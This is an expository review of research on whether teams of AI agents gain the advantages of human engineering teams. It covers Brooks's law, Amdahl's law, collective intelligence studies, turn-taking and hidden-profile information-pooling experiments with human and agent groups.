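# Whether Many Coordinated AI Agents Would Reproduce the Advantages of Human Engineering Teams

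## What a team adds and how agents differ from people

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, write and run programs, look at the results and continue over many steps. An agent team is several agents that work towards one goal and can share work or messages. AI companies already offer such teams for programming, often made up of copies of a single model. Whether a company running 1,000 agents has anything like 1,000 engineers, or even one good team of ten, depends on why human teams do better than individuals and how many of those reasons still hold when the members are copies of a program.

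### Why engineers work in teams

The simplest reason to use a team is that its members can work in parallel. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975) estimated that IBM's OS/360 operating system, whose development he had managed, took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. At that rate, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years.

Teams also pool knowledge. Suppose a battery pack fails only if its cells are cold during fast charging. The electrical engineer knows how the charger ramps up and the chemist knows how the cells behave near freezing, so neither can find the fault alone.

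Discussion is a separate benefit, because it can help even when nobody contributes a new fact. Brooks describes Harlan Mills's idea of a ten-person "surgical team", in which one chief programmer (the surgeon) designs and writes the program and the other nine support the work. One of the nine, the copilot, knows all of the code and has the main job of thinking through the design with the surgeon and criticising it. The surgeon tries ideas on the copilot and is free to ignore the advice.

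The same team has a tester, who works out test cases from the specification, so a surgeon who has misread it has some chance of finding out. It also has a "language lawyer", an expert in the odd corners of a programming language, whom two or three surgeons can share. Such specialisation helps only if the surgeons know whom to ask. Psychologists call this arrangement transactive memory, which *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* defines as members' own knowledge and skills, together with their beliefs about who knows what. According to *When curiosity counts more* (2026), it helps partly because people who trust a colleague's expertise spend less time verifying what the colleague tells them. However, less verification can also let more mistakes through.

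### Measuring what a team adds

A team's output is hard to judge without a suitable comparison. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) imagine a study in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups pull more, but this doesn't show that group work is effective, because four people's separate efforts add up to 400 kg. The gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what they do achieve is called process loss. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* traces the idea to the psychologist Steiner in 1972. Groups can also have process gains, for instance when weaker members work harder in company than they would alone.

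What a team's members could achieve together depends on the task. If they are writing independent test cases, their efforts add up. If they are looking for the cause of a crash, one right answer is enough, so the team's potential is that of its best member. If they are preparing a release that needs every component to work, the weakest contributor sets the limit. In the crash example, each extra engineer helps less than the one before. If each has a 50% chance of finding the cause, two have a 75% chance between them and three have 87.5%, but a twenty-first raises the chance by less than one in a million. This assumes that the engineers fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they tend to make the same mistakes.

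A team can also get a problem wrong when one member already has the answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance in which US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner worked on a problem together. About a tenth of the crews chose a different answer when the pilot had already solved it, and a third did when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had.

Research on decision-making groups compares a group's performance with that of its own members. A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member working alone, and strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition of strong synergy to agent teams. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) uses a slightly stricter definition for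 human groups, which must do better than their best member.

A group may not outperform even its average member. Meslec and colleagues had 146 students rank twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the Canadian winter, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. On average, the groups did no better than their average member and fell 5.5 points short of their best member. The best members averaged about 21.5 points.

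*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. The task, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* explains, was to assign students to rooms under a set of constraints, and the researchers made it more complex by adding students, rooms and constraints. On the complex versions, the groups' solutions were somewhat worse, but the groups were more efficient because they worked so much faster. Most engineering is surely closer to the complex end, so results from simple laboratory puzzles may understate the advantage of teams.

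Neither baseline accounts for the extra computing that a team uses. Four agents use roughly four times as many tokens as one (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, used here to measure computing), and a single agent with four times the tokens could search for longer, check its work or start again. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing the team's performance by the best that one agent can do on the same total budget. Collaboration has added something only if this ratio is above 1; otherwise, any apparent advantage came from using more tokens. This third baseline is rarely practical for people, because one engineer cannot work four people's hours before the same deadline, but it is easy to run for agents. Of the three baselines, it matters most to whoever pays for the computing.

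The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict on a team. In a hypothetical case, four agents, each built on a different model, get a list of 100 bugs. Working without contact and with a million tokens each, they fix 40, 45, 50 and 65 bugs, an average of 50. Working as a team with four million tokens in all, they fix 70. That is 20 more than the average member, which is weak synergy, and five more than the best member, which is strong synergy. But suppose the strongest agent, given all four million tokens, fixes 80 alone. The ratio of team fixes to single-agent fixes is then 70/80, or 0.875, and the team looks like a poor use of money. If the four agents' separate fixes cover 78 different bugs, there is also process loss, because the team fixed eight fewer bugs than its members did without contact. The team could still be the right choice if it finishes three days before the single agent.

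### Why adding workers brings less than it promises

Managers usually add people to save time. Brooks is best known for his warning, now called Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but his reasoning is quite specific.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do twelve man-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team makes only two man-months of progress that month. At least seven man-months of work then remain for five people to do in one month. Redividing the work among five people instead of three also discards some finished work and lengthens testing. He estimates that the product will be as late as if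 nobody had joined.

Training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but communication can grow much faster. If every worker must coordinate with every other, n workers have n(n−1)/2 paths between them. That is 120 paths for a team of 16 and 499,500 for a team of 1,000. Sending everything through one lead cuts the 1,000 workers' paths to 999. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same choice arises in computer networks, where a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck and everything stops if it fails. Brooks's compromise was to divide people into surgical teams of ten, so that a project of 200 people has only 20 minds to coordinate, with 190 paths between them instead of 19,900.

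Suppose that communication were free. Some work must still happen in order: someone has to settle an interface before others can build on it, and nobody can test the whole system until the parts exist. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on N workers, the job goes faster by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 5% of the work is sequential, p is 0.95, and 16 workers give a speed-up of 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/16), or about 9. A thousand workers give 19.6, and adding more can never raise the speed-up above 20. So on a job that is 95% parallel, which is generous for software, 1,000 perfectly coordinated engineers finish about twice as fast as 16. Brooks's rule of thumb allots a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If extra workers could speed up only the coding, the whole project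 could never run more than 1.2 times as fast.

The law applies to a fixed piece of work, so it hardly limits a company that gives its 1,000 agents 1,000 unrelated jobs. Forecasters of automated research often combine all such losses from working in parallel into a single number, the parallelisation exponent λ, and count N researchers working at once as N to the power λ researchers.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of AI agents. They gave sets of twenty programming subtasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model, and did this with three models from around the start of 2026. When 90% of the work can run in parallel, the law limits five agents to a speed-up of about 3.6. As predicted, the most parallel tasks sped up most, but two of the three models stayed well below the limit. Across all task types, teams whose subtasks the researchers had assigned in advance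 had a median speed-up of 1.36. Teams that divided up the work themselves had a median of 0.88, which is slower than one agent. Token use often grew faster than speed. On mostly sequential tasks, the preassigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast. Newer models may well coordinate better. Even so, coordination cannot shorten the sequential part of a job, though a faster agent will finish that part sooner.

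### Copies and colleagues

Brooks was writing about people, and copies of a model differ from human colleagues in ways that change some of his calculations. Copies share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, so they also share habits and blind spots, whereas human recruits have each had a different education. Many designers of agent teams try to make up for this by telling one copy that it is the architect and another that it is the tester. Pappu and colleagues observe that such personas are not the same as different knowledge from different training. An agent told to act as a security specialist may look harder for security holes, but it knows no more about security than the other copies do.

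On the other hand, the training that the copies share is very broad. A single model may know how a fast charger ramps up and how a cold battery cell behaves, and it probably knows the programming language's obscure features too. But copies do not share what each has learned on the job. An agent's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, holds the files it has read and the decisions it has made, and the other agents see none of this unless something passes it on. An agent team therefore still needs a memory of who knows what. It has to record which agent has read the payment code, where a human team would record who trained as a chemist.

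Hiring also differs, because a company can start an agent in moments and stop it when the work runs out. It can also fork an agent, which means copying it together with its context, so that both copies begin with everything the original had read. Forking would remove most of the training month in Brooks's example. But the copies diverge after the fork, as each makes choices that the other cannot see, so they have to exchange messages and reconcile their work much as two people would.

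An agent new to a task has to be briefed, which takes many tokens. Suppose an agent has read 40,000 tokens of code to find a fault that takes 2,000 tokens to fix. To hand over the fix, it must write an explanation, and the second agent must then read much of the same code to make the change safely. The handover uses about as many tokens as the whole job, and many times more than the first agent would need to finish the fix itself. Delegation makes sense when the part handed over is large and needs little background, which is also when human teams divide work most easily.

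An agent team may lack an advantage of human teams either because the agents failed to reproduce it or because a single agent made it unnecessary. For example, a team loses nothing by not having a language lawyer if every copy of the agent knows the language as well as one would. Parallel labour is harder to do without, because broad knowledge does not let one agent finish 5,000 man-years of work by the deadline, though a fast agent may need no help on a small job. An agent may not need a reviewer if it can catch its errors by rereading its own code. But if every available reviewer shares its blind spots, a second copy may add little, and the team still needs an independent check.

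If a team of four agents does exactly as well as one agent with the same total token budget, the result doesn't show whether the four collaborated badly or there was nothing to gain from collaborating. To find out, researchers need a task on which the single agent falls short for a known reason, such as a fact it has not seen or an error it keeps missing. They can then check whether the team makes up the shortfall.

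## Turn-taking and group intelligence in people and language models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as a single factor, general intelligence or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether a group that is good at one kind of work is also likely to be good at others. They concluded that it is, and that a group's general ability had more to do with how evenly its members shared the conversation than with how intelligent they were. If that also held for agents, evening out their turns would be a very easy way to improve a team, because software can control how turns are shared.

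### A general factor for groups

Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a varied set of tasks. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups and ended with an architectural design problem that resembled research and development work. Members also took an intelligence test on their own.

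Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other.) The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between groups. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next for only 18%, which is about what psychologists find for individual intelligence. In the second study, the figures were 44% and 20%. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor c, for collective intelligence. A group's c score predicted how well it played checkers (r = 0.52), although the checkers results weren't used to calculate c.

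Members' own intelligence was a much weaker predictor. Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the highest scorer's. Among 63 people who did the design problem alone, intelligence predicted results (r = 0.33). When groups did the same problem, c was a significant predictor of their results, but members' average intelligence was not.

Three other measures correlated more strongly with c than members' intelligence did. The researchers tested social sensitivity (r = 0.26) by asking people to judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of their eyes. They also measured the variance in how many speaking turns each member took (r = −0.41), using electronic badges in some of the groups. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower. The proportion of women also correlated with c (r = 0.23), largely because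 women scored higher on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

### Why equal turns may not be the cause

The turn-taking correlation is the largest of the three, but it comes only from groups that wore badges. Given its size and significance level, there were probably about 40 such groups. In a regression with all three measures, each had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant.

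Even a well-established correlation would not show that equal turns make a group more intelligent. Woolley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, but the groups decided who talked. Equal turns may well help, because they give quiet members a chance to mention a fact or an objection. But a group's intelligence could also lead to equal turns. If everyone understands the problem, everyone has something to say, whereas if only one person understands it, that person will do the talking. Social sensitivity could also explain both, since socially sensitive people may notice when a colleague wants to speak and make better use of what the colleague says. In that case, evening out the turns in an insensitive group would help little.

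To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the turn-taking and nothing else, which is hard to do with people. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity, some with an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitators sent many messages but had little effect on how evenly the people took part.

### The dispute over individual intelligence

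*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reports three studies, which tested 106 groups in Britain and India. Members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, according to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024). Bates and Gupta also tested the claims about turn-taking, empathy and the number of women, and found that these did not determine how well groups did (*Want a smart team?*, blog post, 2017).

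The two results are far apart. A correlation of 0.15 means average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the variation in c, while 80% implies a correlation of about 0.9. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Bates and Gupta used a statistical model of the ability underlying the group scores, and such models usually give higher figures than raw correlations. The choice of tasks probably matters too. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between average IQ and the group's score on pattern puzzles, a type of question also used in the IQ test. The correlation with the total score across five group tests was only 0.24. Studies whose group tasks resemble an IQ test are therefore likely to find that IQ explains much of the variation in group scores.

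The main reply came from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-authored. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for c, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. How a group collaborated was the strongest predictor of c, followed by individual skill and then group composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that the collaboration measures were about twice as important as individual skill.

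This is a much larger body of data than the critics have, but the 22 studies were all the team's own. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples from various laboratories. Every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. This pattern is worrying, though weak studies are common on both sides, and about 80% of those in the review were too small to detect the correlations being tested. The experiment with 29 groups has the same problem. Its correlation between social sensitivity and group IQ was 0.27, almost the same as Woolley's 0.26, but with so few groups a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant. The experiment gave even less support for turn-taking, since groups with more uneven turns scored slightly higher (r = 0.19), although this could easily be chance.

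Supporters of c can fairly claim that it predicts later performance. In the 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, c had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the test battery, compared with 0.06 for average IQ. But the IQ figure comes from five samples, and in earlier meta-analyses, which were not about c, the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance was 0.28. Critics can claim that ability clearly matters on some tasks and that nobody outside the original circle of researchers has fully reproduced c. Neither side has shown that making turns more equal would improve a given group's performance, and a designer of agent teams would need evidence of that.

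### A c factor in agent teams

With agents, it is even harder to separate how well a group works together from how able its members are, because models differ so much in ability. In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models. The models were already old at publication and ranged from GPT-3.5 and small open models to a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Each agent answered a question, saw the answers of the agents connected to it, and revised its own answer over two or three rounds. In some groups every agent was connected to every other, in some a single agent was connected to all the rest, and in others the connections were random.

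The groups answered exam questions, solved mathematics problems, found legal chess moves, wrote short programs and composed sentences from lists of required concepts. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.55, about twice the human figure, and one factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of a c factor for agents. Bates and Gupta would predict the same result, since a group of strong models should beat a group of weak ones at nearly everything.

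Zhou and colleagues argue that the way agents collaborate matters more than their ability. In their statistical model, "skill congruence" accounted for more than 50% of the total predictor importance, and the members' average ability for 37%. In a human group, skill congruence means that the most capable people put in the most effort. Zhou and colleagues measure it in agents as the correlation between an agent's ability and its number of connections, so a group scores highly if its strongest model has the most connections. Skill congruence is therefore partly a measure of individual ability.

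The same study tests equality fairly directly. Zhou and colleagues treat uneven numbers of connections as the counterpart of uneven speaking turns. They arranged five different models in six ways, once with every model connected to every other and five times as a star with a different model at the centre. The star with the strongest model at its centre was usually the best of the five stars, and it also beat the fully connected group while using fewer messages. So at least in this small comparison, a very unequal group did better than an equal one because its best member had the most connections.

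Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, reported an apparently opposite result. They ran teams on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question, debated for two to four rounds and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader sent instructions to three subordinates, or to two managers with two subordinates each, and then made the final decision. The questions tested common sense, multi-step reasoning, social understanding and recognition of veiled hate speech.

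Flat teams were on average 5.26 percentage points more accurate than hierarchical teams. On the common-sense questions, for example, Qwen's flat teams got 85% right and its hierarchical teams 75%. The advantage was significant for common sense and multi-step reasoning but not for the other two tasks. The two studies can be reconciled because the agent at the centre of the star-shaped groups was a stronger model than the others, whereas a leader that runs on the same model as its subordinates has no better judgement than they do and can still overrule a correct majority. The flat teams also reached decisions differently from the hierarchical ones, so their advantage may come entirely from voting rather than from equal turns.

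### Personas and thinking about the others

If copies of one model are too alike to gain much from talking, a designer can try to make them different. When Muralidharan and colleagues gave agents personas that specified age, gender, ethnicity and type of occupation, accuracy fell by 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones. The losses are small, but there was little reason to expect a gain, since personas add no knowledge. An overview for the OECD reports that human groups with moderately diverse cognitive styles, or ways of thinking, have the highest c, but that groups also need some way of integrating their perspectives.

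In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl, who also led the 2021 analysis of human groups, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, with the goal of making the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents reason identically, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they cannot reach a target such as 304. They can alternate forever between 30 each, which is too low, and 31 each, which is too high. To succeed, some agents must change their numbers while others keep theirs. Human groups reliably do this by taking on different roles.

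Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. Agents received only the rules in the first condition, the rules and detailed personas in the second, and all of this plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do in the third. Riedl then measured synergy, which here means information about what the group will do next that agents' guesses provide only in combination. This differs from the weak and strong synergy used to compare scores. Groups in all three conditions showed signs of it. Personas made the differences between agents' behavior more consistent, and the instruction to think about the others increased this further. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents had that instruction, which suggests that these groups had settled into a coordinated pattern.

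However, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups hit the target. In a further analysis, the instruction appeared to help indirectly by increasing synergy, but the effect fell just short of significance. The evidence for synergy is also indirect. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, although the combined result across all groups was highly significant. In a preliminary experiment, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

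The results for other models suggest that thinking about colleagues can hurt as well as help. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating. But Qwen3, the only model that reasoned at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile its own search with the group's confusing feedback, whereas a person would presumably have given up and guessed.

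### Creativity in agent teams and human teams

The studies above compare agent groups only with other agent groups, but *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with human teams. The researchers collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 from agent teams, all with three or six members. The six problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and a deliberately odd one about singing in the shower, which was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

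Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, the average agent-team idea would beat about 93% of the human ideas. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty, where the agents averaged 0.532 and the people 0.309. Usefulness was practically the same, at 0.583 and 0.569. The raters judged ideas as written, so the study shows that agents propose more unusual ideas that sound about as useful, but an engineering team would still have to find out which ones work.

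Little of this advantage came from teamwork. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, far above the human teams. The researchers compared these scores with those of each model's best team format, which ranged from 0.298 to 0.345. That choice favors the agent teams, yet a single agent's lead over the human teams was still 70% to 80% as large as theirs. Doubling the team from three to six members did not help agents or people. Personas made GPT-4.1's ideas more useful but less novel, with no overall gain.

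Discussion did matter for GPT-4.1. Its teams averaged 0.212 when the agents proposed and rated ideas without discussing them, less than GPT-4.1 scored working alone. They averaged 0.308 when the agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. The format made less difference for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. At o3's higher reasoning setting, the best and worst formats were only 0.023 apart. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models already do internally what discussion does for GPT-4.1. If so, better models make this advantage of teams unnecessary, at least for coming up with ideas. Both models date from 2025, and current models reason much more.

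Conversation also seems to work differently in human teams and agent teams. Hu and colleagues represented each message as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then traced each discussion's path through that space. Both kinds of team had more creative ideas when their discussions ranged widely. Human teams also did better when each turn followed smoothly from the one before, but this made no difference for agent teams.

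### What equal turns indicate

When people share a conversation evenly, it is usually because they chose to. Someone paused, someone else noticed that a colleague had a point to make, and the colleague thought it worth making. The evenness is therefore a sign of attention to other people, even if it does nothing by itself. The eyes test may pick up the same thing. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, scores on the test predict c equally well in groups that meet online, so the skill involved is apparently broader than reading faces. (Critics writing in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) doubt that online groups always have a c factor at all.)

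A scheduler can give agents perfectly equal turns without any of this. Suppose three agents are looking for the cause of a crash, and the scheduler gives each five turns. The first agent proposes a cause, and the other two spend all their turns agreeing with it and restating it. This group would score perfectly on the badge measure even though it considered only one possible cause.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared discussions among three agents with 500 group chats among people. The groups worked on versions of the Wason task, in which players decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule is true. Everyone answered alone first and could change their answer during the discussion. The agents could ask for an urgent turn, pass or leave, and when none asked for an urgent turn, the software balanced their turns. The table shows the results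 for people and for groups of copies of one model, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Group | Evenness of turns (1 = equal) | Average gain in score from discussion | Members who started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.12 | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.12 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 51.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.87 | 0.05 | 12.2% |

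The smallest Qwen model took turns slightly more evenly than people did, but it gained a sixth as much from discussion and usually abandoned right answers. Agents running gpt-oss-20b were the best at holding on to right answers, yet they took turns less evenly than people. Five rows are too few to establish a rule, but they show that equal turns do not guarantee a useful discussion. Tak and colleagues found that agents followed the majority more than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and were less likely to bring up a choice that only one of them had made.

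Groups of Qwen3-14B did better than groups of people on at least one measure, finishing above their best member's initial score in 49.7% of runs, compared with 18.4% for people. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be more likely to keep a correct answer when others disagree.

How agents use their turns probably matters more than how many they get. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which discussion stops helping once agents withhold disagreement more often than some critical rate. Its analysis of real conversations between agents fits this pattern. Agents that reason more tend to do better alone, but they can make the team less accurate because they absorb the answers they see and share only the evidence for their own. The rate of withheld dissent depends partly on the task and the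 instructions, so designers can try to lower it. This rate is a better thing to monitor than the number of turns, but it is harder to measure because someone has to work out what an agent could have objected to and didn't.

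## Whether a group uses what only one member knows

An experimenter who decides what each agent knows can much more easily tell what an agent has failed to mention. Psychologists do this with a hidden profile, a decision task in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option and the facts known only to individual members reveal the right one. A group should choose correctly if it pools its facts instead of following its first impressions, which lead to the wrong option. Psychologists have given such tasks to people since the 1980s, and AI researchers now give them to agents.

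### How shared facts mislead

Suppose four engineers must choose between two suppliers of battery cells, A and B. Of the eight relevant facts, all equally important, five favor A and three favor B, so A is better. All four engineers know the three facts in B's favor (it is cheaper, delivers faster and offers a longer warranty) and one fact in A's favor (its cells are lighter). Each engineer also knows one fact in A's favor that nobody else knows. One, for example, has seen A's cells charge safely in the cold. So each engineer knows three facts in favor of B and two in favor of A, and all four would vote for B.

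No voting rule can help, because nobody prefers A. Discussion can help, but several engineers have to share their private facts. If two do, the two who kept quiet now know four facts for A and three for B, but the two who spoke know three for each. Everyone has more reasons to choose A only after a third engineer shares.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains why this often doesn't happen. People mention only part of what they know, and a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a shared fact has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of coming up, and a private fact has a 30% chance. The chance that at least three of the four private facts come up is only about 8%. It may be even lower, because people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already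 prefer, and all four engineers start out preferring B.

### Human groups

Stasser and Titus had 228 students, in groups of four, choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes, while each rival had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. When everyone read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. In two other versions, each student read only part of the profiles. In one of these, each student saw only two of A's positive attributes but all four negative ones, and all four of B's positive attributes but only one negative one. About 18% of groups across these two versions chose A. Students' recall afterwards indicated that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted pictures of the candidates.

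*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 later studies and found much the same. Groups talked far more about shared facts than private ones, and groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

Groups fail in this way even when their members' interests don't conflict. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave all members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, and the groups still chose the worse option most of the time. Going over the shared facts thoroughly doesn't help either. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount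 of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### Groups of agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts leave North Hill as the only option. The task is harder than choosing a battery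 supplier because each agent's fact hardly seems worth mentioning on its own.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running ten sessions per task. After discussion, agents that had each started with only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among agents than when one agent had them all.

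Newer open models have the same problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents that took turns speaking in a fixed order. The groups got 43.1% right, compared with 95.4% for agents that had all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the biggest improvement so far. Groups of four copies of a Claude model discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, so the shared facts misled the weaker groups.

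| Group | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 from HiddenBench | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All 65 | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's own | not given | about 85% | nearly 100% |
| Other Claude models | Anthropic's own | not given | 17–36% | nearly 100% |

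On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 did, discussion closed 54% of the gap between first answers and full-information scores for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. People therefore pooled information better than GPT-4.1, though three tasks is a very small sample. Mythos 5 closed most of the gap on Anthropic's tasks, so copies of one model can pool what they know. But it still got about one case in seven wrong, when a single copy with all the facts would almost never have failed. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, which may be right, but most of the evidence is a single large jump in performance.

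### Getting private facts into the discussion

A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because nobody acts on them. To find out which, Li and colleagues forced every agent to reveal everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason from the facts but hadn't shared them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks that people had also done. Longer discussions didn't reliably help, since accuracy on those tasks was lower after 20 rounds than after 15.

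A simple procedure worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before deciding. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 got 80% of the 18 tasks right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72.7%. The gains might be smaller on other tasks, because Flash's starting score on these 18 was far below the 55% it got on the whole benchmark.

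Babu and colleagues had software manage the discussion. After every message, it estimated how uncertain the group was, how much the agents disagreed and whether the message had added anything new. It then chose the next step, such as challenging the leading answer or asking the agent that had spoken least for a fact it hadn't yet shared. When the software used simple rules to choose, DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups reached the correct answer every time. However, it tried out alternative steps before committing to one, which uses extra tokens, and asking for unshared facts is a strong hint that such facts exist and matter.

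In a hidden profile, the facts that only one member knows always point to the right answer. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that a model got 91% of HiddenBench right when given only the private facts, and 6% when given only the shared ones. On such tasks, a team would do very well by simply favoring whatever the fewest agents know. Imel and colleagues then wrote 60 new decision problems and varied who knew the helpful facts and who knew the misleading ones. Across these variations, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping facts at random. In real projects, a fact that only one agent knows may well be misleading.

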